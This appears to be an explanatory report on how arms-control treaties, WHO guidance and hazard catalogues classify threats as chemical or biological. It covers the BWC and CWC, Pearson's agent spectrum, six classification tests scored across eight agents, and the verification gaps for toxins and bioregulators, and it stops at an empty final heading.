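# How dual-use risk taxonomies divide chemical from biological threats

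## Why threats are sorted into chemical and biological

A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into classes. Governments, treaty bodies and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence use these taxonomies to decide which dangers to control and who should control them. For weapons of mass destruction, the usual top-level classes, or domains, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Roughly, a chemical weapon poisons its victims and a biological weapon infects them. Sarin, a nerve agent, and the bacterium that causes anthrax are easy to place. Ricin, a poison that the castor oil plant makes in its seeds, is harder to place, as are many other substances.

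Most chemical and biological dangers are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials or tools can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Botulinum toxin, which a bacterium produces, causes paralysis by blocking signals from nerve to muscle, and doctors use the same effect to treat muscle spasms, according to the National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011), a US review of scientific trends that bear on the biological weapons treaty. In 1920, the French delegate René Viviani told a League of Nations committee that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture, and that this would be harder than with guns and ammunition (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Many of the battlefield poisons also had commercial uses. A taxonomy of dual-use risks therefore has to do more than list forbidden items, because many of the items on such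 a list would have legitimate uses.

A boundary that diplomats drew for disarmament can also end up in documents with a different purpose. UNDRR's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, an entry in a hazard catalogue from the United Nations disaster-risk office, takes its contents from the lists and the definition in the chemical weapons treaty.

### What the label decides

The most direct consequence of labelling a threat chemical or biological is legal. A threat labelled chemical falls under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors whether states comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes three kinds of inspection under the CWC: routine inspections based on what a state has declared, challenge inspections to establish the facts of possible non-compliance, and inspections in response to an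 allegation that chemical weapons were used.

An activity labelled biological falls under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which has no inspectorate. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added verification, but the talks collapsed when the United States withdrew its support. *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Edwards, Novossiolova et al., 2022), a review of the chemical and biological regimes, reported that the treaty's support unit had only three permanent staff. Classifying an activity as chemical or biological can therefore determine whether any international inspector has a right to examine it.

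Agencies also tend to consult different experts depending on the label, asking chemists and toxicologists about chemical threats and microbiologists and virologists about biological ones. The label affects testing too, since several AI developers set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards) separately for each domain. The separation is incomplete, though, because the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use covers both kinds of weapon, and nobody has to settle the classification before invoking it.

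### How poison and disease came under separate treaties

Modern chemical warfare began on 22 April 1915, when German forces released around 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres (European Union Institute for Security Studies, *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*). All the major belligerents then began researching gas. France and Germany also set up much smaller biological programmes during the war.

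States signed the Geneva Protocol, the first lasting international response to chemical and biological weapons, on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force in February 1928. In a single page, it named the two categories separately but put them under one ban. It repeated an existing condemnation of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare".

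The Protocol forbids only the use of the weapons in war and leaves states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. As Zanders explains, it also works like a contract between its parties. If one belligerent broke it, the other could retaliate in kind, and it did not bind a party fighting an enemy that had never joined. Many governments stated this in formal reservations, most of which they have since withdrawn. The Protocol had 146 parties in April 2025, and most countries and legal scholars now regard its ban as customary law that binds every state.

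For some time it seemed possible that a single treaty would abolish both chemical and biological weapons. A British initiative ended that prospect in the late 1960s by proposing to deal with biological weapons first. Edwards and colleagues, drawing on earlier historical work, describe the choice as "political rather than technical" and as the path of least resistance. According to The Trench's *Taking stock of the chemical weapon ban* (2014), the disarmament consultant Ralf Trapp told a Rome meeting that diplomats separated the two because governments saw different military utility in them. These explanations are fairly compatible, since a ban is easier to negotiate on a weapon that armies consider less useful, but neither source sets out the archival evidence. Both accounts imply that the boundary between the treaties does not rest on a scientific finding about where chemistry stops and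 biology starts.

The BWC, the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological and toxin weapons, to destroy any they hold or divert them to peaceful purposes, and not to help anyone else obtain them. The treaty does not explicitly ban use, which the 1925 Protocol it supplements already prohibits, but its parties cannot lawfully have a weapon to use. It has fifteen articles and, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), 189 member states.

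The ban on chemical weapons took almost two decades longer. Negotiators argued over its scope, how intrusive inspections should be and what to do about suspected cheating. During those years, Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale, including against the Kurdish city of Halabja in 1988. The CWC of 1993, which has 24 articles and three annexes, bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It also obliges states to destroy their weapons and production facilities. Both conventions commit each party "never under any circumstances" to engage in the activities they prohibit, which closes the loophole for retaliation that the Protocol left open.

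As Trapp summarized the result, the two conventions have similar, partly overlapping scopes but completely different means of verification and enforcement. Because of that last difference, classifying a borderline agent as chemical or biological has practical consequences.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both rely on the general purpose criterion, which bans any agent held for hostile purposes, whether or not it is on a list.

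Article II of the CWC defines chemical weapons in two steps. It first defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, temporarily disable them or cause them lasting injury. It then counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a purpose the convention does not prohibit. Those purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose, so a laboratory that needs a few milligrams of a nerve agent for research cannot stockpile it.

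Chlorine is the usual example of a dual-use chemical. It is an ordinary industrial chemical when a waterworks uses it to disinfect drinking water, but a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. The CWC's ban is not limited to the chemicals on its three Schedules, which states must declare and open to inspection. Chlorine is on none of them. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* cites it as an unscheduled chemical that industry uses very widely and that attackers have used as a weapon in recent times.

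Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has an equivalent, which covers biological agents and toxins that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means for preventing disease, as with a vaccine.

The drafters worded the ban this way partly because chemists can evade a ban that lists chemicals by name. Graham Pearson, who directed Britain's Chemical Defence Establishment at Porton Down, made the point in 1990 with an example from drug law. Southern California had outlawed fentanyl by name, and illicit chemists altered the molecule slightly to make a drug the law did not cover. In *Chemical & Biological Warfare*, Pearson warned that a weapons treaty based only on named chemicals would run the same risk. According to The Trench, the drafters also wanted to cover poisons that nobody had yet invented.

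Hostile purpose is a very good criterion for deciding whether something counts as a weapon, but it is much less useful for deciding whether that weapon is chemical or biological. Hostile purpose looks the same in both domains, so anyone classifying an agent also needs to consider some other property of it.

### A spectrum between the two

Describing the middle ground between chemical and biological threats requires three terms. A pathogen is a microorganism, such as a bacterium or a virus, that causes disease. A toxin is a poison that a living organism makes, or a synthetic copy of such a poison. A bioregulator is a molecule that the body uses to control its own functions and that does harm in the wrong amount. Examples include hormones such as insulin and the neurotransmitters that carry signals between nerve cells. The National Research Council points out that toxins range from small molecules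 to large proteins, so they share an origin and an effect but not a chemical structure.

Pearson's 1990 article drew a now-standard picture of how chemical and biological threats relate. He wrote that a decade earlier, two separate categories would have been adequate, one for the chemical agents of the world wars and one for the microbes that military programmes had studied. By 1990 he thought a continuous range described the possibilities better, and he drew it as six boxes in a row.

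| Class, in Pearson's order | His examples | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chemical agents | Mustard, nerve agents, cyanide | Poisons |
| Emerging chemical agents | Toxic industrial, pharmaceutical and agricultural chemicals | Poisons |
| Bioregulators | Peptides (short chains of amino acids) | Poisons |
| Toxins | Saxitoxin, mycotoxins, ricin | Poisons |
| Genetically manipulated biological agents | Modified bacteria and viruses | Infects |
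| Traditional biological agents | Bacteria, viruses, rickettsia | Infects |

Pearson saw only one clear break in the spectrum, between the four classes of non-living chemicals and the two classes of living organisms. He wrote that the boundaries among the four chemical classes depend on the definitions used. Later writers call toxins and bioregulators mid-spectrum agents because they lie between the classical poisons and the pathogens.

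Even the clear break does not match how militaries sorted their own arsenals. Pearson's article lists the six biological agents that the United States had turned into weapons by 1969, and two of them, botulinum toxin and staphylococcal enterotoxin B, are non-living poisons produced by bacteria. The American programme evidently classified them by source, while Pearson's row classifies them by their effect on the victim. Both choices are defensible, but they put the same toxins in different domains.

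Pearson wrote in *Supplementary memorandum*, evidence he later gave to the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, that he had developed the spectrum while trying to improve public understanding of these weapons. The spectrum implied that a defence programme should seek protection against a broad range of agents instead of one agent at a time. A continuous scale suits defence well because a respirator has to work wherever on the scale the agent falls. But a regulator who must decide which office handles a substance has to divide the scale somewhere.

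### Convergence

The line between chemical and biological threats has become harder to draw because the methods of chemistry and biology increasingly overlap, a trend scientists call convergence. Chemists can now synthesise molecules that once came only from organisms, including peptides, proteins and the genetic material of some viruses. Biologists can engineer organisms to make chemicals that were once extracted from plants or made in chemical factories. The National Research Council cites yeast that researchers modified to produce artemisinic acid, which manufacturers convert into a malaria drug.

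A Polish defence ministry statement from 1983, which Pearson quotes, predicted that the differences between chemical and biological weapons would soon disappear altogether. That was too strong, since a virus can still spread from person to person and a nerve agent does not. The narrower claim that a growing number of agents fall between the two categories has held up better. In 2011 the National Research Council expected researchers to characterise more toxins and bioregulators, learn more about how they act, and find easier ways to produce and deliver them. It also noted obstacles to misusing bioregulators, including how quickly the body breaks them down.

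The convergence of biology and chemistry weakens any classification based on how a substance is made. Tucker (2010), in *The convergence of biology and chemistry*, argued that it had already opened gaps in enforcement, because the CWC's routine inspections did not cover production by biological processes or the chemical synthesis of most natural toxins. The CWC's ban still applied in both cases, since Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Tucker wanted broader inspections and expected political resistance to them.

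Few people have responded to the convergence of chemistry and biology by proposing to merge the two weapons treaties. An advisory panel to the OPCW concluded in 2011 that this convergence does not by itself bring the two legal regimes together, and it recommended closer cooperation and joint technical reviews. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, still describe the conventions as inherently connected by the threat of toxin and bioregulator weapons. But the institutions remain separate, as do most of the lists, tests and safeguards that other bodies have modelled on them.

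Some threats fit both the chemical and biological domains, or neither, and their classification depends on which test the classifier applies. For example, a peptide that occurs in wasp venom and that chemists can also synthesize could reasonably be placed in both domains. It may also end up in neither if the people responsible for chemicals regard it as a natural product and the people responsible for biology look only for living things.

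## Six tests for telling a chemical threat from a biological one

Treaties, medical manuals and government catalogues use six tests between them to tell chemical threats from biological ones. The tests are based on an agent's natural origin, molecular type, method of manufacture, way of causing harm, ability to replicate and spread, and intended use. Many disagreements about borderline agents arise because two people correctly apply different tests. For example, the wasp-venom peptide is biological if classified by where it comes from, but chemical if classified by how it harms people, because it poisons them.

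### Natural origin

The simplest test is whether a living organism makes the agent. *Introduction and History*, a book chapter on chemical warfare agents, explains that the term usually excludes toxins for historical reasons, and that writers often treat them as a subgroup of biological agents instead. It makes some practical sense for one set of rules to cover both an organism and its toxin, because a laboratory that keeps the botulism bacterium can also have botulinum toxin. But the chapter adds that there is no basic difference between a toxin and a synthetic poison for assessing toxicological risk.

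A strict origin test would class hydrogen cyanide as a toxin, although armies have used it as a poison gas and few people would think of it as biological. It occurs in some 400 varieties of plant and in certain animals, and at least one bacterium makes it, according to WHO's *Public health response to biological and chemical weapons* (2004). The same test would class the chilli extract in pepper spray as a toxin.

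Most people who use the origin test count a synthetic copy of a toxin as a toxin, since the molecule is the same. US law also includes derivatives, so a molecule that no organism has ever made can count as a toxin because it resembles one. Crowley and Dando (2022), in *Toxin and Bioregulator Weapons*, use the US wording as a working description but acknowledge that it is broad and open-ended. They found no agreed definition of a toxin among scientists or arms control specialists.

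### Molecular type

Drug regulators already sort medicines partly by what they are made of. The National Research Council quotes the US Food and Drug Administration's account of biologics, which are medical products of biological origin such as proteins, nucleic acids or living cells. Most biologics are complex mixtures that are hard to characterise, whereas chemists usually know the structure of a synthesised drug. The equivalent rule for threats treats small molecules as chemical threats, and proteins, nucleic acids and whole organisms as biological ones. A laboratory might well prefer this test because an agent's structure affects which instruments can detect it, and because the answer does not depend on who made the agent or why.

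Toxins show the weakness of classifying threats by molecular size. Saxitoxin, which causes some shellfish poisoning, has a molecular mass of 301 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), while ricin is a protein of about 65,000 daltons. Both are natural poisons, but the test classes saxitoxin as chemical and ricin as biological. The test's practical advantage is also only partial. OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, notes that detection systems for both toxins have long relied on biological methods such as antibody tests.

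Peptides are even harder to classify because they are short chains of the same amino acids that make up proteins. The OPCW group puts the boundary between a peptide and a small protein at roughly 50 amino acids. Insulin has 51, so it would just count as biological. A molecule's effect on the body does not change suddenly at that length. As the National Research Council points out, all biological molecules are also chemicals, so any line of this kind is a convention.

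### Method of manufacture

The method of manufacture is an attractive test for verification because an inspector who visits a plant can see whether it has chemical reactors or fermenters. The CWC's rules on declaring ordinary chemical plants use a version of this test. States must declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals "by synthesis", but governments disagree about whether that phrase covers production by microbes or enzymes. The OPCW group found that they had adopted different practices as a result. Two identical plants in different countries could therefore have different obligations. The same disagreement led to the gap in inspections that Tucker described in 2010.

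The group itself thought that any process designed to form a chemical substance should count as synthesis, though exemptions for plants making alcoholic drinks or biofuels might be justified. In effect, it proposed dropping the manufacturing test for declarations, because its definition would treat a fermenter and a reactor the same way.

There is a good case for abandoning the manufacturing test. When the group reported, companies already used biological processes to make more than 50,000 tonnes a year of lactic acid and of several other commodity chemicals. The group cited a trade magazine's forecast that such processes would account for about 10% of chemical production by 2020. Researchers have also used chemical synthesis to make a biological agent, poliovirus, in 2002. A strict manufacturing test would classify the lactic acid as biological and the poliovirus as chemical, which would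 not help anyone assess the threat from polio.

### Poisoning or infection

WHO's guidance for public health authorities classifies weapons that work through infectivity as biological and those that work through toxicity as chemical. Pearson's spectrum also has its one clear break between infectivity and toxicity.

Doctors have good reason to prefer this test because they need to know whether a patient could infect the staff. WHO advises that patients poisoned by staphylococcal enterotoxin B, a bacterial toxin once in the American arsenal, need no isolation or quarantine because the illness is an intoxication. A doctor who went by the toxin's bacterial origin might quarantine them unnecessarily. Under WHO's working definitions, an isolated toxin used as a weapon is therefore a chemical weapon, although WHO notes that the BWC also makes it a biological weapon.

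The test works less well on bacteria that do their damage with toxins. In one common kind of food poisoning, *Staphylococcus aureus* grows in badly handled food, and people fall ill within hours from toxin that has already formed there. The anthrax bacterium, by contrast, infects its victim and then releases toxins inside the body. Anthrax is fairly easy to classify under WHO's definition because the infection has to come first. It's less clear how the definition applies to the food poisoning, where a living organism makes the toxin but need not infect anyone.

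### Replication and spread

A cloud of poison dilutes as it travels, while a pathogen can multiply inside each person it infects. This difference strongly affects worst-case estimates. WHO describes the release of a contagious agent such as smallpox as particularly threatening because it could start a pandemic. In 1969 WHO defined biological agents by replication, as those that depend on "multiplication within the target organism". The OPCW group also dealt with replicating organisms separately from toxins and bioregulators.

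An agent can replicate without being contagious. The anthrax bacterium multiplies in its victim but very rarely passes from one person to another. It therefore counts as biological under a test that requires only replication, but not under one that also requires contagion.

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the protein misfold too, as in mad cow disease. Prions have no genes and are not alive, but they do increase in number in the body. WHO's 2004 working definition groups them with viruses, on the biological side. Gene therapists use viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and commonly disable them so that they cannot multiply. A strict replication test would exclude these disabled viruses from the biological domain, although they still consist of protein and nucleic acid and still enter cells as other viruses do.

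### Intended use

Both weapons conventions apply this test through the general purpose criterion. WHO points out that without this criterion, a ban on phosgene, the main lethal gas of the First World War, would have denied some plastics manufacturers a raw material, and a ban on growing pathogens in bulk would have threatened vaccine production.

A limit on toxicity would not have solved the problem, because no threshold could separate poisons from everything else. Any substance is toxic at a high enough dose, as the chemist Stefano Costanzi points out in his encyclopedia article *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2020).

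Intended use differs in kind from the other five tests because it describes the people who hold the agent. Origin, structure, the ability to replicate and the method of manufacture describe the agent or its history. Intended use can therefore change while the agent stays the same. If a government diverts phosgene from a plastics factory into artillery shells, the phosgene becomes part of a weapon but is still chemical. If a weapons programme takes over a vaccine laboratory's stock of bacteria, the stock is likewise still biological.

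Herbicides also show that intended use separates weapons from non-weapons, not chemical agents from biological ones. Costanzi explains that herbicides used against plants fall outside the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon, because the definition concerns harm to people and animals. They would fall inside it if someone used them to poison people, but they would not become biological. The table below therefore gives no answer on intended use for any agent.

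### The tests applied to eight agents

The table below is the report's own illustration, not a published scale. It applies all six tests to eight agents and gives the share of answered tests that come out "biological". The answers depend on a few rules:

- **Natural origin** is biological if an organism makes the same agent in nature, even when the sample in question is a synthetic copy.
- **Molecular type** is chemical for small molecules and biological for proteins, nucleic acids and organisms. Short peptides get no answer.
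- **Manufacture** means the usual route for legitimate supply, or the stated route for the synthetic virus.
- **Replication** is biological if the agent can multiply in a victim, whether or not it then spreads to other people.

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid painkiller. The peptide is substance P, a chain of 11 amino acids that carries signals between nerve cells. According to WHO, interest in bioregulators as possible weapons began with substance P in the 1960s. The virus is a copy of a natural one, made with genetic material from a DNA synthesiser.

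| Agent | Natural origin | Molecular type | Manufacture | Way of causing harm | Replication | Intended use | Share "biological" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 0/5 = 0 |
| Anthrax bacterium | Biological | Biological | Biological | Biological | Biological | No answer | 5/5 = 1 |
| Ricin | Biological | Biological | Biological | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 3/5 = 0.6 |
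| Saxitoxin | Biological | Chemical | Biological | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Fentanyl | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 0/5 = 0 |
| Organophosphate insecticide | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 0/5 = 0 |
| Peptide bioregulator | Biological | No answer | Chemical | Chemical | Chemical | No answer | 1/4 = 0.25 |
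| Virus from synthetic DNA | Biological | Biological | Chemical | Biological | Biological | No answer | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Sarin, fentanyl and the insecticide score 0, and the anthrax bacterium scores 1. The synthetic virus scores fairly close to 1, losing points only on manufacture. Ricin, saxitoxin and the peptide fall in between, roughly as one would expect from Pearson's spectrum.

The exact scores should not be taken very seriously. They rest on an unargued choice of six equally weighted tests, and a different choice would change the scores of the agents in the middle. For example, the tests for way of causing harm and replication agree on all eight agents, so the table arguably counts one property twice. Treating them as a single test raises ricin from 0.6 to 0.75 and saxitoxin from 0.4 to 0.5. It also lowers the synthetic virus from 0.8 to 0.75, level with ricin, which is odd because the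 virus can cause an epidemic and ricin can't.

The scores also depend on how each test is defined. If the replication test required spread from person to person, the anthrax bacterium would score 0.8. If the origin test were based on the source of the particular sample rather than on whether the same agent occurs in nature, the synthetic virus would fall to 0.6. Sarin scores 0 under all of these variations. The table is therefore better evidence of which agents' scores depend on the choice of test than of how biological each agent is.

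Fentanyl and the insecticide score 0 even though people argue about how to classify them. Those arguments are mostly about whether a drug or a pesticide should count as a weapon, which the five tests that produce answers don't address. Sarin and the insecticide have identical rows. Both are organophosphates, a family of phosphorus compounds, and both block the same enzyme in the nervous system. They differ greatly in potency, which none of the six tests measures, and in what people make them for. Intended use is the only one of the six tests that could separate them, and it would do so by distinguishing a weapon from a farm product.

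### Chemical biology and changes of domain

Researchers in chemical biology use chemical methods to study and alter living systems, and use parts of living systems to do chemistry. The field's products are hard to classify in any taxonomy based on manufacture, because the same product can be made by different methods.

Adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, is a harmless example. The OPCW group listed it among the chemicals that companies were producing, or planning to produce, in large biological facilities. The molecule is the same whether it comes from petroleum or microbes, but under a manufacturing test, the petroleum product counts as chemical and the microbial product as biological.

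The agents in the table would also change score if they were made differently. Drug companies regard chemical synthesis as the cheapest way to make many small peptides, but engineered organisms could make them too. A batch of substance P from engineered bacteria would score 0.5 instead of 0.25, although tests on the pure peptide might show no difference. Suppliers extract saxitoxin from natural sources in the small amounts needed for shellfish test kits. Chemists have also synthesised it, and a synthetic batch would score 0.2 instead of 0.4.

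An organism's classification can even change from one generation to the next. Scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed the natural genetic material from a bacterial cell and put in a synthetic genome, and the resulting cell grew and reproduced. The OPCW group noted that they had not built an organism from scratch, since they used an existing cell. Still, someone classifying by origin could call the first cell chemical because its genome was manufactured. Its descendants carried copies of the same genome, but they would have to be classified as biological because they came from ordinary cell division.

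Engineered enzymes blur the test in another way. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Researchers improve them by directed evolution, in which they repeatedly mutate an enzyme, then select and copy the better versions. In work on decontamination, one enzyme with 11 mutations was 15,000 times as effective as the natural version at breaking down the nerve agent cyclosarin. It descends from a bacterial enzyme, but no bacterium makes it in nature, so even its origin is debatable. And if a factory uses an enzyme for one step of an otherwise conventional synthesis, it's not obvious whether the product counts as chemical or biological.

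Modified peptides differ slightly from natural ones. Drug companies have screened many variants with chemical alterations not found in nature, often because the body breaks down natural peptides too quickly for them to be useful as medicines. A variant of substance P with one unnatural component would lose its only "biological" answer, on the origin test, and score 0, the same as sarin. It might still act on the same receptor as the natural peptide. Crowley and Dando point out that even minor modifications can give a peptide markedly different physiological properties, so a new label could sometimes be justified. But the alteration changes the answer to the origin test whether or not the variant behaves differently.

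In 2014, the OPCW group saw no known advantage in making nerve or blister agents by biological means. It thought that some commentators might have overstated the potential of peptides as incapacitating weapons, and it rated the threat of misuse as low at the time. The reclassification problem therefore mainly concerned industrial chemicals and mid-spectrum agents rather than the classical weapons. The group expected these judgements to age and recommended that the OPCW consider reconvening it periodically, for example every five years.

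### One label or several

Once a classifier has an answer from each test, the number of answers to keep depends on whether the taxonomy is single-label, which puts each threat in exactly one class, or multi-label, which allows several.

The main advantage of a single label is that everyone knows which office is responsible for each threat, and nobody counts an incident twice. But choosing one label discards whatever the other tests revealed. WHO's table of agents that states have stockpiled or otherwise weaponised since 1946, for example, puts every agent under one heading, with hydrogen cyanide among the "blood gases" and pepper extract among the tear gases and other disabling chemicals. WHO evidently wanted one label per agent but found that these two needed a second, so a footnote to the heading for toxins adds that they are toxins as well.

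Some authors prefer to add a third class. *The Handbook of Chemical and Biological Warfare Agents, Volume 2* puts mid-spectrum agents in a class of their own, which avoids having to call ricin simply chemical or simply biological. But each agent still gets only one label, and there are now two boundaries to draw instead of one. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether hydrogen cyanide is a classical chemical agent or a mid-spectrum one. There is also no third treaty or inspectorate to cover the new class.

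A multi-label scheme can record that ricin has both chemical and biological features. UNDRR's *Biological Agents*, an entry in the same hazard catalogue as the agency's page on chemical warfare agents, partly does this by noting that the CWC also covers toxins. The extra labels help because people need to know different things about an agent. A doctor can see from ricin's row in the table that it poisons and does not multiply, and a laboratory can see that it is a protein. Neither could learn this from the word "chemical" or the score of 0.6.

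When an agent has two labels, each office may assume that the other is dealing with it, and neither does. Toxins in effect already have two labels, since both weapons conventions cover them. In the foreword to Crowley and Dando's book, Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, describes toxin and bioregulator weapons as an often overlooked area where the conventions overlap. He adds that Crowley and Dando regard the overlap as a gap. Crowley and Dando suggest that governments interpret the treaties' rules on toxins differently partly because there is no agreed definition of a toxin.

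In principle, a taxonomy could give ricin two labels and still name one office that has to act first. The OPCW group, like the 2011 advisory panel, more modestly recommended closer contact between the two conventions' experts. The group also suggested that the OPCW's Director-General might ask governments to consider knowledge of biology when they nominate scientists to its advisory board.

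## Toxins and bioregulators under two weapons treaties

Few specialists dispute that a state that loads ricin into a weapon breaks both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They disagree about whether the two bans leave toxins better or worse controlled than other poisons, and most of that disagreement is about who checks compliance.

### How the treaties word their bans

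Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if they have no peaceful justification. The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon also covers toxins, though it does not use the word. It includes toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and toxins are chemicals that poison people or animals.

Both phrases mean that the treaties cover toxins regardless of their origin or method of manufacture, so saxitoxin made in a chemist's laboratory has the same legal status as saxitoxin from shellfish.

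The CWC's definition covers only harm to humans or animals, while Article I of the BWC doesn't specify a victim. A toxin that harmed only crops could therefore fall under the BWC alone.

The CWC also allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but the BWC's text has no such exception. This matters for pepper spray, whose active ingredients come from chilli peppers. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) argues that using these irritants in armed conflict would violate both conventions. Police use is clearly lawful under the CWC if the types and quantities fit the purpose, but whether it is lawful under the BWC depends on whether policing counts as a peaceful purpose.

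Neither treaty mentions bioregulators. Crowley and Dando argue for including them because the body's own chemical messengers become "de facto toxins" when someone introduces far too much of them. The CWC covers bioregulators more directly, since it applies to any chemical that harms people through its chemical action. Applying the BWC requires showing that the bioregulator is a toxin or some other biological agent, and there is no agreed definition of a toxin.

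Modified versions of natural molecules raise the same difficulty. Crowley and Dando write that both treaties are meant to cover synthetic analogues, but also complain of long-standing ambiguities in the texts. The CWC's wording seems safer here because it doesn't require anyone to decide how closely a new molecule resembles a natural one.

### The Schedules and their two toxins

The CWC's three Schedules determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that have been used as weapons, such as sarin, or are closely related to those that have. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry does make in bulk, such as phosgene.

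Schedule 1 carries the strictest rules. States may hold only limited amounts of these chemicals, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and must declare the facilities that make them. An unlisted chemical is still illegal as a weapon, but its makers face lighter rules or none.

Ricin and saxitoxin are the only toxins on the Schedules, and both are in Schedule 1. The OPCW's 2014 working group noted this without explaining the choice, as did *Promote the Antidote* (2026), a report on toxins by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, whose members are mostly former US officials and legislators.

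The criteria for Schedule 1 may partly explain why it lists ricin but not botulinum toxin. They favour poisons with a record as weapons and few legitimate users. Ricin was used to kill the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in 1978, well before states concluded the CWC. Botulinum toxin has a longer military history, but it is also a widely used medicine, and listing it would heavily restrict the companies that supply it. This is an inference from the criteria, and it does not explain why Schedule 1 also omits toxins that have no medical use.

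Saxitoxin is a small molecule and ricin is a large protein, so the pair at least covers both ends of the range of toxins. This makes it hard to argue that the CWC applies only to toxins that resemble ordinary chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules list only two toxins. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, the OPCW's scientific advisers identified nine toxins as the most relevant to security, and seven of them, including botulinum toxin, are on no Schedule. No bioregulator is scheduled either. Crowley and Dando report claims by Soviet whistleblowers that Soviet scientists studied peptides in the 1980s for their power to alter mood and thought. They add that nobody has found evidence of a finished bioregulator weapon, so the case for listing particular bioregulators is weaker than the case for listing known toxins.

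### Who declares and who inspects

Every party to the CWC must declare any chemical weapons it holds, whether or not the chemical is on a Schedule. It must also declare many peaceful activities, and OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites to verify the declarations. BWC parties have no equivalent duty to accept inspectors.

The treaties also differ on reporting defence research. According to Crowley and Dando, the CWC requires states to report each year on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons, while the BWC process only encourages them to submit similar details as a confidence-building measure. Crowley and Dando found the resulting public information inadequate. Even for the United States, which they consider far more open than many countries, they could not establish the purpose of all the toxin research they identified.

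The table below shows how the rules apply to five kinds of agent. "Routine checks" means the CWC's regular declarations and inspections of specific chemicals held for peaceful purposes.

| Agent | Banned as a weapon by the BWC | Banned as a weapon by the CWC | Routine checks under the CWC | Inspections under the BWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Ricin and saxitoxin | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
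| Botulinum toxin and other unlisted toxins | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Bioregulators | Yes, if they count as toxins or biological agents | Yes | No | None |
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | No | No | None |

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) both ban botulinum toxin as a weapon, but neither provides for routine inspections covering it. Sarin is banned only under the CWC, which does require regular inspections for it. The lack of routine checks on toxins that, like botulinum, are not listed in the CWC's schedules is the best evidence that the two treaties fit together poorly.

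Other CWC provisions narrow this gap. A state that had made a botulinum toxin weapon would still have to declare it, and other states could demand a challenge inspection. But a state hiding such a weapon would presumably not declare it, and another state would need some reason for suspicion before demanding an inspection. Routine inspections are useful partly because they don't require prior suspicion.

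### Plants that make chemicals with organisms

The CWC requires ordinary chemical plants to declare output above 200 tonnes a year if they make chemicals "by synthesis", but its rules leave open whether production using microbes or enzymes counts as synthesis.

The problem dates from the negotiations in the late 1980s, when, according to the OPCW's 2014 group, negotiators concentrated on the processes that armies had used to make nerve and blister agents. Industry was already making many chemicals by biological means, but the inspection rules were not designed for the plants that made them. The OPCW's Director-General told a review conference in 2008 that the differences needed to be recognized and that the legal overlap with the BWC needed further study.

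The working group's broad definition counts any process designed to form a chemical. It would cover even a brewery, so the group suggested exempting alcoholic drinks and biofuels. A large fermenter could meet the definition without warranting inspection. The group expected many newer biological plants to exceed 200 tonnes a year, but left open how relevant they were to chemical weapons. Officials and governments would have to assess that before deciding on exemptions or new thresholds. The group also asked the OPCW's staff to study whether such a plant could feasibly be converted to make chemicals of concern. Whether a plant can be converted matters more than whether it meets the definition, because inspecting one that can make only lactic acid would reveal very little.

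The dispute about synthesis has little direct effect on toxins, because the 200-tonne threshold is suited to industrial chemicals and no plausible toxin programme would reach it. A broader definition of synthesis would bring inspectors into more biotechnology plants, but a small toxin laboratory still would not have to be declared.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board endorsed the group's interpretation in 2012, before the group finished its final report. The board's advice does not bind governments, and national practices still differed in 2014. The agenda in OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) has no item on the meaning of synthesis, although delegates reported on informal consultations about the chemical industry. One agenda is weak evidence of what individual governments now require from their companies, but it suggests that the question was not close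 to a collective decision in March 2026.

### Gap or double cover

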